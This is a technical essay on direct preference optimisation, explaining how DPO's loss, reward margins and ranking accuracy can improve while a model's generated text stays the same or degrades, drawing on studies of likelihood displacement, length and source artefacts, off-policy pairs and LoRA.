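Their own training runs avoid both problems. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 pairs from the training set. In the run they show in detail, with Pythia-2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that had started in the wrong order were in the right one. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially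 only long after the model had begun to overfit. Limited transfer to new data can't explain this, because the model had trained on these pairs.

These experiments date from 2024 and used a single dataset, with models that were small or mid-sized even then. The theorem holds for any model because it is algebra, but the 10% figure depends on the data, the settings and how good the reference model is. A current model might start with a different set of errors. Later theoretical work has kept the basic diagnosis. One example is the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues on solutions that improve on the reference model but still favour the rejected answer.

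### When a better ranking means better text

A model can rank pairs well and still write poor answers, so Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate. They took checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B during one epoch of DPO and had a GPT-4-based judge assess 500 answers to training prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still declining when win rate fell, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising test loss, was absent.

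Chen and colleagues got a similar result by multiplying $c$ in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, which controls how strongly the reference model's ranking affects the loss. At 0, the reference model drops out, and any loss below 0.693 means a correct ranking. At 1.25 and above, where the reference model's influence was strong, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

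More generally, *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that improving the DPO loss does not always improve the win rate. This is partly because the loss weights answers by how often they appear in the dataset, while the win rate weights them by how often the model writes them. An answer outside the dataset can therefore become very common in the model's output without affecting the loss.

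Their simplest counterexample has one prompt and three possible answers. Raters prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The reference model writes only A and B, and writes A more often. All the training pairs come from its own samples. The probabilities below are invented to fit this set-up, assuming that raters are unanimous, that beta is 0.1 and that identical answers count as half a win.

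| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Probability stays on A and B | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.608 | 65% |
| Most probability moves to C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.608 | 6.5% |

In both trained models, A is nine times as probable as B, up from 1.5 times in the reference model. The two models therefore have the same loss, reward margin and accuracy, even though one of them produces the worst answer 90% of the time.

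The RLHF objective would rule that model out, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the model writes something the reference never would. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but its loss on A and B has no term for C, so it doesn't penalize this failure during training. Sampling pairs from the starting model doesn't help either, because the starting model never produces C.

New samples throughout training would eventually include C, but Zhang and Ranganath show that the DPO loss still wouldn't track the win rate. In another example, A is by far the best answer but starts at only 10%, with B at 50% and C at 40%. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. One model leaves A at 10% and moves B to 60% and C to 30%. Calculated from these probabilities at a beta of 1, its loss is 0.69 and its win rate against the starting model is 51%. Another model raises A to 80%, with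 B at 0.1% and C at 19.9%. Its loss is worse, at 0.86, but it wins 78% of the time. The figures printed in the paper differ from these, but they also give the second model both the higher loss and the higher win rate. Its loss is high because B has become much less likely than C, which hardly affects the win rate when the model usually writes A.

These examples prove that the loss and the win rate can disagree, but not that they usually do. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, DPO with stronger regularisation improved the win rate about as much as theory predicted. With weaker regularisation, the win rate improved less than predicted, which fits the finding that ranking accuracy tracks the win rate better while the model stays near its reference.

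### How both answers can lose probability

The move to C in the table is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. The loss lets the chosen answer become less probable because the margin still grows if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more. A chosen answer with a log-probability of −60 nats can gain at most 60 nats, since no probability exceeds 1, but the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen answer.

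It may still seem odd that the chosen answer should fall, given that DPO's gradient includes a term that pushes it up. The two answers share the same weights, so lowering the rejected answer also affects the chosen one. Let $u$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and $v$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. DPO moves the weights in the direction $u - v$. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

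$$\text{chosen: } \|u\|^2 - u \cdot v, \qquad \text{rejected: } u \cdot v - \|v\|^2$$

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for answers of any length. The chosen answer falls when $u \cdot v$ is greater than $\|u\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. For example, if $u$ has length 1, $v$ has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen answer falls by 0.6 units and the rejected answer by 2.4. The chosen answer gains 1.8 units relative to the rejected one, so the loss still falls.

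When the chosen answer's probability falls in this way, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by more. Its absolute probability need not, although Jian and colleagues claim that it must. If the chosen answer drops from 40% to 36% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.5%, the ratio between them rises from 40 to 72, but the chosen answer loses 4 percentage points and the rejected one loses only 0.5.

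In a small test with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities during DPO. The probability of the chosen answer rose slowly and later fell, while that of the rejected answer fell throughout. The expression for the chosen answer changed from positive to negative, matching this rise and fall. One plausible reason for the late reversal is that improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients, so $v$ may grow as training makes the rejected answer less probable.

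*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works inside the model when each answer is a single token. A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state, which depends on the text so far, and the token's unembedding, a vector specific to that token. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference between their unembeddings. This may also raise the logit of a third token that is neither answer.

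Suppose unembeddings had two dimensions, one for how affirmative a token is and one for how common it is in conversation. With the invented values below, "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). If training adds that vector to the hidden state, each token's logit changes by the sum of its two coordinates.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
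| "No" (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| "Yes" (in no pair) | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

The log-probability of "No" relative to "Never" has risen by 2 nats, as the loss requires. But "Never" is even less affirmative than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

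| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

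Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, so displacement doesn't require interference. It also occurred in base models without supervised fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Displacement can be harmless, as in the last row. The chosen token lost 96 percentage points, but a user would have seen "yes" or another form of "Yes" in its place. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The worst reversals of meaning came from pairs whose answers meant nearly the same thing. The difference between "No" and "Never" has little to do with refusing or agreeing, whereas "Yes" and "No" differ mainly in the intended direction.

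For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the model's hidden states over all positions in each answer, take the dot product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. This has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. A high score means that training on the pair is likely to lower the probability of its chosen answer. In experiments on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. The derivation is approximate because it assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, but this result suggests that the approximation is useful.

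### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, some other answer must become more likely. For a third answer whose log-probability has gradient $t$, a small DPO step changes that log-probability in proportion to $t \cdot (u - v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the corresponding gradients for the chosen and rejected answers. The third answer therefore becomes more likely if $t$ has a larger dot product with $u$ than with $v$, regardless of the answer's quality.

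Jian and colleagues present a theorem that when the chosen answer's probability falls, probability moves mainly to the answer that was already most likely under the model. This may often be true, but their stated condition concerns only the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers, which aren't enough to determine which other answer gains probability.

Their experiment does show that DPO can raise the probability of a model's most probable answer even when no training pair includes it. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then used five correct ones as the chosen answers and five incorrect ones as the rejected answers. They left out the model's most probable answer, which was not a preferred one. DPO made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected answers less probable, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more probable.

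This result suggests another way the scores could improve while the text stays the same. If the answer the model already produces gains probability along with the chosen answers, greedy decoding will continue to select it. Reward accuracy would be high and the chosen answers' rewards would be positive, but the logs would not include the answer that users see. The experiment covers only one prompt and one very small model, so it is hard to say how common this is.

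Razin and colleagues used preference training on real safety data to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. When they removed the pairs with high CHES scores, the refusal rate no longer fell, which is good evidence that pairs of similar responses had caused the drop.

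Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked the logarithm of the chosen and rejected answers' combined probability. It fell under DPO, and the probability of the rejected answers fell faster than that of the chosen ones. They conclude that probability was moving to answers outside the dataset.

That conclusion needs care when answers are long. A 100-token answer may have had a probability of 10⁻²⁶ before training, so even losing all of it would free a negligible amount for other answers. The model's text changes only if large numbers of similar answers also lose probability. Cho and colleagues think this is likely, given how language models generalise, but the pair's total probability doesn't measure it. The one-token experiments avoid this problem because the chosen token held most of the probability. Training for 100 epochs on so little data also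 makes the effect easy to see but gives little evidence of its size in an ordinary run.

Benchmark results after DPO are correspondingly mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jian and colleagues report that DPO reduced a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy from 44.3% to 35.4% and LLaMA-3.2-1B's from 50.5% to 49.6%. Cho and colleagues found that DPO raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's total score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 23.0 to 25.3. Both groups propose modified losses that do better, but neither comparison shows how much displacement contributed to the plain DPO result.

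### How to recognise displacement in the logs

A developer whose model still complies with every harmful request needs a different remedy from one whose model has started to give new, worse answers. The margin and reward accuracy can't separate these cases, but the logged rewards of the chosen and rejected answers can help. Consider two invented runs at a beta of 0.1 in which every pair behaves like the average:

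| | Chosen answer gains | Both answers fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer's implicit reward | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Rejected answer's implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Reward margin | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reward accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | +8 nats | −5 nats |

A negative reward for the chosen answer means that it is less probable than under the reference model. In the run on the right, its probability has fallen to less than a hundredth of what it was. This is likelihood displacement, and ranking accuracy doesn't reliably reveal it either. If the rejected answer was more probable at the start, its probability may fall so far that the chosen answer ranks above it, even though both have become less probable.

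The Manacá run described earlier belongs in the left-hand column because its chosen refusals had an average reward of +0.85 and the sampled text did not change. If both rewards are close to zero, as in that model's first round of training, the run has probably changed the probability of each answer too little to affect what the model writes.

The average chosen reward can hide displacement in a minority of pairs, so the whole distribution is worth checking. Users may not notice the effect of a negative reward. A drop of 5 nats over a 40-token answer averages only an eighth of a nat per token, which may leave the opening and the greedy output unchanged. A positive reward doesn't rule out gains by a third answer, as the multiplication example showed.

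The developer can tell unchanged output from displacement by generating several answers to the same prompts from the reference model and the trained model, with the same decoding settings. If the trained model shows the wanted behaviour no more often and its answers are otherwise similar, the problem is unchanged output. If its answers have changed but don't resemble the chosen ones, and the chosen rewards are negative, displacement is the more likely explanation.

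## How accidental features of the pairs raise the scores

A growing reward margin means the chosen answers have gained probability relative to the rejected ones, whatever the reason. If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually longer or come from a particular model, DPO can widen the margin by making long answers or that model's style more probable. Such features are dataset artefacts, which separate chosen from rejected answers but are not the preference the developer wanted to teach.

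### A rule that ignores quality can score 90%

Any change to the weights that favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones lowers the DPO loss, and a change that does so for nearly every pair lowers it fastest. The reason one answer is better often varies with the prompt. One pair may differ in a date and the next in tone, so their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. An accidental difference that is the same in most pairs produces gradients that add up.

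Suppose each of 10,000 pairs has a gradient with two components, one of length 1 in its own random direction and one of length 0.1 in a direction shared by all pairs. The random components add up to a vector of length about 100, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of pairs. The shared components add up to a vector of length 1,000. An accidental feature that produces the shared component therefore dominates the early updates, although it contributes only a small part of each pair's gradient. The intended preference can also have a shared component, so DPO doesn't always learn the accidental feature first.

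According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues (2026) give a more formal account. They trace DPO's reliance on a spurious feature to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected answers, and to its correlation with the features that ought to matter. They also show that training on ties reduces this reliance overall. Both answers in a tie are equally good, so a margin based on length or style raises the loss.

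Length gives the simplest example. Say the chosen answer is longer in 90% of the pairs, and a model's margin depends on length alone. It is $m$ when the chosen answer is longer and $-m$ when it is shorter. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -0.9 \log \sigma(m) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest at $m = \log 9$, or about 2.2, where it equals 0.325. The model has then removed more than half of the initial loss of 0.693 without learning anything about quality. At a beta of 0.1, this requires a relative change of 22 nats per pair.

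The table compares this length-only rule with a second rule that identifies the better answer 90% of the time regardless of length.

| Test pairs | Length-only rule | Quality rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out pairs from the same source | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs with answers of equal length | 50% | 90% |
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter | 0% | 90% |

A developer can find out whether a model has memorised individual training examples by testing it on pairs held out from the same dataset. This test can't reveal whether the model has learned an artefact of the training pairs, because the held-out pairs contain the same artefact.

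The exceptions push the model towards features other than length. When the length-only rule has reached its best margin, the gradient weight on the 90% of pairs that follow the rule has fallen from half of beta to a tenth of it, while the weight on the exceptions has risen to nine-tenths of beta. The exceptions are a tenth of the data but carry half of the total weight. If an artefact separates every pair, there are no exceptions, so the loss can approach zero on the artefact alone, and the gradient fades before the model has learned much else.

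Only some artefacts affect what the model writes. If DPO favours longer answers, users may well get longer answers. But if the rejected answers contain stray formatting that the model never produces by itself, making that formatting less probable raises every score without changing anything users see.

### Length reaches the sampled text

Length was the first of these artefacts to attract much attention. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) cites Park and colleagues (2024) for the basic explanation that length and preference are correlated in many datasets, so the model learns to associate long answers with high reward. Park and colleagues added a penalty for length differences to the loss.

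The loss probably makes the problem worse. The margin is a sum over tokens, so a longer chosen answer has more tokens that can add to it. An increase of 0.05 nats per token adds 5 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 400. Remedies can change the sum or the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SamPO, which samples the token-level terms to balance the two answers, and LIFT, which adds explicit length instructions to the training prompts.

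*BA-DPO* (2026) reports results on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by human annotators. After ordinary DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote answers 96 tokens longer than its reference model's, and an 8-billion-parameter model's answers were 68 tokens longer. The paper also compares how well the implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices on held-out pairs that differ in length and on pairs that don't. The gap was 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger. If these are differences in accuracy, the length-only rule above would have a gap of 0.4, so the models relied only partly on length. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the longer answer is sometimes better.

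The correction methods in the same comparison also show that changes in the scores can differ from changes in the text. R-DPO, a variant with a length penalty, removed 77–89% of the extra tokens, bringing the generated answers nearly back to their old length. But its gap became negative, at −0.04, meaning that the implicit reward was now higher for the shorter answer in pairs where length differed. SamPO's answers were even longer than those of ordinary DPO.

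The choice of settings doesn't seem to explain the problem. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares DPO with a variant that balances the gradients of the two answers, at 16 combinations of learning rate and beta. On AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length, the variant had the higher corrected win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations. In 14 of the 16, its corrected rate was also higher relative to its uncorrected rate than DPO's was, which suggests that length accounted for more of DPO's wins.

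Language models that label the pairs can introduce their own length artefact. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares using GPT-4o as a judge with always preferring the answer from the larger of two models. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the other labels. The paper suggests this is probably because language-model judges favour longer responses and pass this bias on through the labels.

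A length artefact can also occur alongside real improvement. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which both answers questions about images and generates images. For question answering, they used 1,300 pairs of answers written by Janus-Pro itself. They chose the better answer in each pair using an automatic score based on the number of correct details, with a penalty for very short answers.

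After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version's average score on new questions rose from 2.49 to 2.75 out of 6. Its answers were 9.4 words longer on average, and Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of the improvement to this extra length. The other 58% remained after they controlled for length. The total gain was significant before they corrected for the number of comparisons in the study (p = 0.005), but not after.

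### When chosen and rejected answers come from different models

Many developers take the chosen answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weaker model or the model they are training, so that no one has to compare the answers. But then every habit of the strong model, such as the phrases it uses often or its use of lists, marks an answer as chosen.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what this does to safety training. They ran supervised fine-tuning on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using general and safety data. They then ran DPO with seven sets of pairs, all built on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They measured the result on 100 responses to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

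The table averages their attack success rates over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
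| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of eleven models, by reward model | Worst of the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

For each of the six models, the attack success rate was lowest with pairs written entirely by the model itself. The chosen answers come from the same source in both rows with human-chosen answers, but replacing the rejected answers with the model's own output roughly doubled the average rate. The quality of the chosen answers therefore can't fully explain the differences.

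Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When each pair combined a GPT-4o answer with one of the model's own, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 for the chosen answers and near 0 for the rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when the model had written both answers. The DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, as one would expect if an artefact distinguished the answers in every pair, but it fell slowly on the self-written pairs.

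Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest with moderately separable pairs. Results were worse with very separable pairs and with pairs that the classifier could barely separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the barely separable pairs may carry too little information about safety.

They tried to find the responsible feature but couldn't. With human-chosen answers paired with the model's own, attack success was 51%. Matching the average lengths of the two sides gave 49%, removing stray markers and list symbols gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 responses per test, any of these differences could be noise. Length, formatting and relevance may each account for too little of the difference between two models' writing for removing one to matter.

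Another explanation, which has little to do with style, is how the chosen answers were selected. In the three worst rows of the table, a fixed rule marked the external answer as chosen, whether or not it was safer. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably good refusals, and DPO would have made those less probable. In the rows with much lower attack success, a reward model or a person had compared the answers. Those rows include the two pools of different models, whose rates of 28% and 22% are closer to the 14% for self-written pairs than to the 54–57% for the fixed rules.

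Using a pool of models also weakens the style artefact, because the same model can supply the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of chosen and rejected answers coming from distinguishable sources. The results table leaves out the models before DPO, so its rates allow a comparison between datasets but don't show whether a given run left its model's behaviour unchanged or made it worse.

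In a separate set of runs with general-purpose prompts, average scores on five general benchmarks hardly depended on the source of the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 56% to 58%. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense with multiple-choice questions, so they give little information about the text the models write.

The rule that a larger model's answer is better sometimes works. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses it as part of its method and reports strong gains from preference training on weak data. Its hypothesis is that a consistent difference in quality between the two answers can be enough to improve a model, even if neither answer is especially good.

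*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests this idea by comparing preference pairs generated by a single pair of models with pairs built using a pool of models and an external judge. The reward metrics differed substantially even though the prompts and the underlying quality difference were the same, which we wouldn't expect if DPO had learned only the intended preference. The paper concludes that using a single pair of models exposes systematic signals beyond that preference. Its theoretical analysis also finds that spurious features are more likely when only a few pairs of models generate the data. This is good evidence that an extra cue exists, but we can't tell from reward metrics what the cue is.

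### Stock phrases and templates

Refusals often use stock phrases, and DPO can lower its loss just by making those phrases more likely. Suppose 1,000 chosen refusals all end with the same 25-token offer to help with something else. If DPO raises the log-probability of each of those tokens by 0.4 nats and changes nothing else, every chosen response gains 10 nats, and at a beta of 0.1 every margin is 1.0. Held-out pairs with the same ending will have about the same margin. Users will see no additional refusals, because the model reaches the closing offer only after it has refused.

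An opening phrase is different because it can change whether the model refuses, as Qi and colleagues found with "I cannot" and "I apologize". But a model can also learn to use such phrases more or less often without becoming more or less safe. Wang and colleagues name them as possible spurious markers but did not test removing them. They also report a second measure of attack success, based on keywords. In AdvBench's standard method, this kind of measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase.

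The two measures sometimes differ widely. By GPT-4o's rating, Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an attack success rate of 4% both after training on the human-labelled pairs and after training on the best and worst answers from eleven models. By keywords, the rates were 90% and 14%, respectively. So the two datasets led to about the same amount of harmful output but very different use of refusal phrases.

The opposite happened with Llama-2-7B. Its keyword rate was 64% both with the human-labelled pairs and with GPT-4o's answers paired against Llama's own, but GPT-4o judged 22% of the responses harmful in the first case and 53% in the second. A developer who measured sampled behaviour only by counting refusal phrases would have misread both models.

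### Training on text the model would almost never write

Off-policy pairs can also keep the generated text from changing, even when they contain no artefact. Suppose a model's own 100-token answers to some prompt typically have a log-probability of −60 nats, while a 100-token answer from another model has −150. DPO on a pair with the other model's answer as the chosen one might raise that answer by 40 nats and leave the rejected answer unchanged. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is then 4.0 and the gradient weight has fallen to under 4% of its initial value. The training log would look excellent, but the chosen answer would still be 50 nats less probable than the model's typical answer.

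Training on an on-policy answer helps mainly because the model writes similar answers, and less because of the answer's exact wording. Those similar answers share openings, phrases and reasoning steps with the training example, so an update to that example is likely to change them too. An update to text from another source may mostly affect what the model would write after openings it never uses.

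Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove an idealised version of this point. They assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. A DPO step then changes an answer's probability only if the answer appears in the dataset, so a poor answer outside the dataset stays as probable as it was. They also show that if a model minimises the loss, one can scale the probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a prompt by the same factor, distribute the remaining probability among other answers in any way, and the loss will still be at its minimum. This generalises the counterexample of Zhang and Ranganath, in which most of the probability moved to an answer that appeared in no pair.

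Real models share weights between answers, so the effect is less strict. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable. So how much DPO on off-policy pairs changes a model's usual answers depends on how similar those answers are to the text in the pairs.

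*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers on mathematics problems, using two Baichuan2 models. The on-policy answers were those GPT-4 judged best and worst among eight of the model's own attempts. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the share of new answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

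| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solution | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B's | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solution | Qwen1.5-7B's | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best result for both models. The 13B model did clearly worse after training on pairs whose rejected answer it hadn't written, and changed little when dataset solutions were paired with its own rejected answers. Neither kind of mixed pair changed the 33B model's results much, but fully off-policy pairs helped it almost as much as on-policy ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that off-policy data degrades DPO, which fits the 13B results well but the 33B results only in part. The solutions also differed in content between sources, which may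 explain some of the differences in results.

### Better samples, in and out of distribution

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether better chosen answers lead to better generated text. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The first version learned from the original UltraFeedback pairs. For the second, the starting model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model scored these and the original chosen answer, and the highest-scoring one became the new chosen answer. The third version used the same procedure, but with new answers written by the second version.

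The researchers compared two versions at a time by sampling eight answers to each prompt from both and counting how often each version produced the highest-scoring answer. The second version beat the first on 52.7% of prompts, the third beat the second on 52.1%, and the third beat the first on 58.6%. Further training on the original pairs didn't explain these gains. Versions trained on the improved answers beat versions trained for the same number of rounds on the original data, winning on 52.4% of prompts after one round and 54.1% after two.

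Kim and colleagues report that rewards rose both in and out of distribution, but their out-of-distribution prompts are the validation split of UltraFeedback, which this report classes as held out but still in distribution. The result therefore shows that the gains extended to new prompts from the same source, but not whether they would extend to a different kind of task. The same reward model selected the training data and judged the answers, so any artefact it scores highly would raise the win rate too.

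The benchmark results may reflect such a problem. Between the first version and the third, accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. Scores also fell on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 80.5% to 77.0%, and on MMLU (general knowledge), from 64.0% to 61.6%. Kim and colleagues call performance largely stable and see no consistent evidence of reward hacking, which here would mean exploiting flaws in the reward model. But the IFEval drop seems too large to dismiss, although it could have other causes.

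The experiment is also mild evidence against a strict version of the source-separability argument. It replaced only the chosen answers, so most pairs probably compared the model's own text with text from other models. According to *More is Less*, the answers in such pairs should be easy to separate by style during DPO. Generated answers still improved, at least in the reward model's scores, so separable sources don't always prevent a useful change.

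### Two failures that better pairs did not prevent

Manacá-1B still refused nothing after DPO on pairs that Menezes and colleagues describe as the model's own. This suggests that off-policy pairs aren't the main reason the text stays the same. The source of the pairs may still matter, because refusals were far from this model's usual output even if it did write the chosen refusals itself.

The nearly perfect accuracy could also be partly an artefact. Refusals and harmful answers differ so plainly that a few stock phrases would be enough to tell them apart. But here those phrases are part of the behaviour that training was meant to produce, and a model that had learned to open with them would have started to refuse. Scoring the model on refusals with different wording would show how much of the margin came from the stock phrases.

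Rao and Rachuri found a different kind of failure in the image-generation half of their study. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of 576 discrete tokens, so DPO applies to images in the same way as to text. One run used 288 pairs, in which the chosen image was a real photograph and the rejected one was the model's own image for the same caption. Another used 153 pairs in which the model generated both images, at different sampling temperatures, and the chosen image was the one that scored higher on an automatic measure of how well an image fits its caption.

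Neither run measurably improved the images. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.87 on CLIPScore, another measure of how well an image fits its caption. It scored 26.74 after the run with real photographs and 26.71 after the run with its own images. For the run with photographs, the standard errors are consistent with a true change of about half a point in either direction, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

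The result suggests that replacing real photographs with the model's own images is not enough to make DPO work here. But the scores barely moved either, so this isn't an example of scores improving while the output stays the same. In the run with photographs, the loss ended at 0.691, almost exactly where it started. If all pairs behaved alike, that would be a relative change of about 0.04 nats, spread over 576 tokens. The question-answering run reached a loss of 0.219 with the same learning rate and number of steps.

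This also limits the claim that DPO quickly learns any feature that separates the pairs. A person can usually tell a photograph from a generated image, but DPO learned almost nothing that separates the two. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to the discrete image tokens. They think image quality depends on how all the tokens fit together, which a sum of separate token log-probabilities captures poorly.

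Their gradient measurements suggest a complementary explanation. The gradients of consecutive question-answering pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.040, against 0.006 for consecutive image pairs. The image gradients were about 14 times as large but much less aligned, so they would have cancelled more over training. A visible difference between chosen and rejected images may not help DPO if each pair changes the token probabilities differently. The study covers only one model family and at most 288 image pairs, and a much larger dataset might still have provided enough of a common direction.

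## How far a LoRA run moves the model

The DPO run that left Manacá-1B's text unchanged trained only a LoRA adapter, while the model's original weights stayed frozen. Most of the evidence suggests that this kind of result comes from the learning rate, the number of steps and beta, and in some cases from rounding errors when developers merge the adapter into the model, rather than from the adapter's small size.

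### What LoRA trains

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix independently. LoRA keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and the number of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

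For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ contain 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together. The full matrix contains 16.8 million, so LoRA trains 0.78% as many. The product $BA$ is as large as the original matrix and can change every weight in it, but not independently. $A$ reduces the 4,096 values of an input $x$ to 16, and $B$ multiplies each of these by a fixed vector and adds the results. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output only within a 16-dimensional space, whatever the input.

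A LoRA adapter probably has enough capacity for a typical set of preference pairs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, compares an adapter's capacity with the amount of information in the training data. By its figures, a rank-16 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter would hold about 88 million bits.

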